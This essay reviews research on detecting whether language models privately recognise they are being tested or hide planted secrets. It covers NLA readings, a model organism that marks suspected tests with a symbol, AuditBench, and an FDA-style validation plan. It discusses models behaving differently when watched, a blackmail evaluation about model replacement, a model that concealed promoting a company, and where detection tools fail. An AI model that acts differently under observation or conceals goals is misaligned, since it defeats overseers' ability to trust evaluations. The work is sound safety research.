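Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers want to measure it because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test, and they can't rely on the model to mention its suspicion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

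Nobody can look up whether a model privately suspected it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three kinds of change that should raise or lower that suspicion and checked whether NLA readings moved as expected. For each transcript, they applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's replies. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader model found a reference to being tested in at least one of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

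The first check compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%, so an evaluation just above the 5% threshold, with a rate of 6%, might not differ from ordinary use.

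Next, they took the model's activations on a prompt that described the interaction as a test, subtracted its activations on a similar prompt that did not, and steered the model with the difference. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, steering towards the idea of a test raised the NLA readings and steering away lowered them, even on question sets where the model never mentioned a test.

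In a final test, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Each result has another possible explanation. The text also changed in the first and last comparisons, so the tool may have responded only to that change. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but it puts the idea of a test directly into the activations, and a tool that detects this might still miss a suspicion that arose naturally. The three results together are stronger evidence than any one alone, because no single alternative explains them all equally well.

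The blackmail evaluation, in which the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, was an exception. The NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model itself did in writing. Part of the reason may be that a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a brief remark about being tested in a reply of several thousand. But the NLA's descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens next to the remark. This failure is worrying because a written suspicion is the nearest thing in the study to a known positive case.

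The readings are also uncalibrated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions. They also warn that their rule of one flag in 50 tokens is arbitrary. The choice of rule matters because, if false alarms were independent, a method that flagged 4% of ordinary transcripts from 50 tokens would flag about a third of them from 500.

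### A model that marks its suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues instead trained a model to reveal, in a form they could score, when it suspected it was being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. In further training, they removed discussion of tests and the symbol from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.

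This model's suspicion varies from one prompt to the next, so the same model gives auditors both positive cases and controls. A Taboo model does not provide both, because it always has its secret.

The model's use of the symbol depends strongly on what the prompt includes about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used the symbol in 5.0% of answers when the prompt identified the model as one of the fictional models. The rate was 94.3% with an added statement that this was an evaluation, and zero with an added statement that it was not. Without such a hint, the model used the symbol on 99.7% of questions in the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Across prompts, its use correlated with how often the original Qwen wrote that a question looked like a test question (0.42), but not with how often Qwen wrote that the user might be testing its behaviour (−0.09). The symbol is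 therefore a reasonable label for recognising an exam but a poor one for recognising a safety test, which matters more to an auditor.

Donnelly and colleagues then used three kinds of tool to predict the symbol from activations. They built all of them on the original Qwen, so the tools could not have learned what the symbol meant. One was the Jacobian lens, which is similar to the logit lens but uses an average estimate of how later layers would change an activation. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each kind of tool, measured just before the model began its reasoning.

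| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests with added hints of a test | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Agent tasks with added hints of a test | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No tool was reliable, and even these scores are probably too high. Each is the best of at least ten versions, and an auditor without labels could not have known which to choose. On the puzzles, a prompt's first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97, so a good score there may have little to do with suspicion.

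One result also bears on the NLA steering experiment, because it shows that a direction can change how a model acts on an idea without being a good way to detect that idea when it arises naturally. Adding a particular direction to the model's activations raised its use of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, but the same direction used as a probe had a median AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

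Donnelly and colleagues studied only one model organism, and its training may have changed how it represents a test. They also did not test NLAs, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Running an NLA on the same model organism would be an obvious next experiment.

### Claims that nothing is hidden

The most ambitious use of a tool is to support a claim that a model has no dangerous secret. The error that matters most for this use is failing to detect a secret that is there, so the evidence has to show that the tool rarely does this.

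Suppose that a tool has a miss rate of p, and that researchers try it on n independent models, each with a secret. The chance that it finds every secret is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

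| Models tested, with every secret found | Exact upper bound on miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A tool that found the secret in all of 20 Taboo models could still miss one in eight such secrets. With 100 models, one miss would raise the upper bound on the miss rate from 3.0% to about 4.7%. No tool described so far comes close to a perfect score on a varied set of secrets. The best in AuditBench led to success in 58% of runs.

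The models also have to be independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If a tool's success depends only on the behaviour, and not on how researchers planted it, a perfect score amounts to 14 successes instead of 56, and the upper bound on the tool's miss rate rises from about 5% to about 19%. Auditing the same model many times does not add independent cases either.

Even with independent models, the bound applies only to secrets like those in the test. Let s be the share of real secrets that are of some other kind. The tool might miss all of these, so the most that researchers can conclude is:

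overall miss rate ≤ (1 − s) × 3/n + s

If s is 20%, a perfect score on 100 models gives an upper bound of 22.4%, and a perfect score on 1,000 lowers it only to 20.2%, so testing more models of the same kind hardly helps. Nobody knows what s is. Researchers can reduce s by testing new kinds of secret, but they can't list every kind in advance.

The choice of prompts matters too. The model that promoted Bird Labs behaved normally with free users, and the probe flagged almost none of its denials to them. An auditor therefore needs prompts that bring the secret out as well as a tool that can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so a clean result on a long transcript would cover only the tokens the auditor chose to read.

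### A validation plan and its cost

A first study could test an NLA as a source of leads on one family of models. The researchers would write down the intended use, then fix the layer, the method of choosing tokens and the instructions to the auditor, using models left out of the later test. A separate team would plant 100 secrets in 100 copies of the model, varying the kinds of secret and the methods of planting as much as possible. The team would also make 100 copies with similar training but nothing to hide. Some of these would play liars on request, discuss deception or repeat false claims they had learned as true.

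AI agents would then audit all 200 models without knowing which had secrets. Each agent would work without the NLA, with the NLA, or with a sham version that described the original model's activations on the same text. If agents did as well with the sham as with the real tool, any improvement over working without the NLA would not have come from reading the secret in the target's activations.

The researchers would report results separately for each kind of secret. These tools often give vague answers, which the researchers could count as positive in one analysis and negative in another. FDA describes this option for ambiguous test results but cautions that it may not be reasonable in every study. If agents found 80 of the 100 secrets, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 87%. That estimate would be precise enough to decide whether the tool is a useful source of leads,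 but the success rate would be far too low to conclude that a model has no secrets because agents found none.

Testing a tool only on planted secrets would not show whether it works on behaviours that arose in ordinary training, so the study should also include behaviours of that kind that developers later explained, such as the Russian replies. The FDA accepts stored samples for validating a medical test if they represent the people the test is for, including unclear cases. By the same standard, a developer would need to keep records of its puzzling and unsolved cases as well as its successes. To support claims about belief, the researchers would also need to repeat the three manipulations of evaluation awareness and try the NLA on the model that marks its suspicions.

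The computing cost looks manageable for a model of moderate size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips to run the reinforcement learning stage of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B. That is 576 chip-hours, or about $1,700 at an assumed $3 an hour, not counting the warm start. Reading one activation takes about 500 output tokens, so reading 50 tokens of a transcript takes about 25,000 output tokens. With four runs per model in each of the three conditions, the study would need 2,400 audits, compared with 896 for each set of tools in AuditBench.

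The test models would probably cost more than the audits. Donnelly and colleagues' single model used about 90 million tokens of invented documents, and they had to check at each stage of training that the model still worked and that the symbol still had the right meaning. AuditBench used far less data per model, but creating a hundred distinct and realistic secrets would still take a lot of skilled work. A developer would also have to repeat at least part of the study for each major new model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that even training the NLA may be too expensive for the largest models.

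### Using imperfect tools in the meantime

Developers will release models before anyone completes such a study, and the alternatives to these tools also have faults. For example, an auditor could ask a model whether it had suspected that it was being tested. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model might combine clues that it had not combined when it acted, or might answer dishonestly. They suspect that an NLA is less prone to the first problem because it receives only one activation at a time, which is plausible but untested.

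The FDA's guidance on devices describes an adjunctive test, which adds information but does not overrule an established method. Auditors could treat interpretability tools the same way. An alarming description would be a reason to start an investigation, but its absence would never be a reason to close one that began for other reasons. Developers could also use NLA readings to decide which evaluations most need to be more realistic, since this only requires comparing readings across evaluations.

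Even this limited use has risks. In AuditBench, agents wasted time on false confessions that a tool had produced. Readers of a system card may also mistake a lead for a finding if they don't know how little evidence supports the tool. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing each lead with the result of its check, including leads that the check didn't confirm.

Such records would also help to validate the tools, because they would come from real audits. They would show how often a lead is right, but not how much the tool misses, since auditors would have investigated only the transcripts it flagged. For medical tests, the FDA's solution is to apply the reference standard to a random sample of the patients who would not otherwise receive it, and to correct the estimates accordingly. In an audit, this would mean fully investigating a random sample of the transcripts the tool had not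 flagged.
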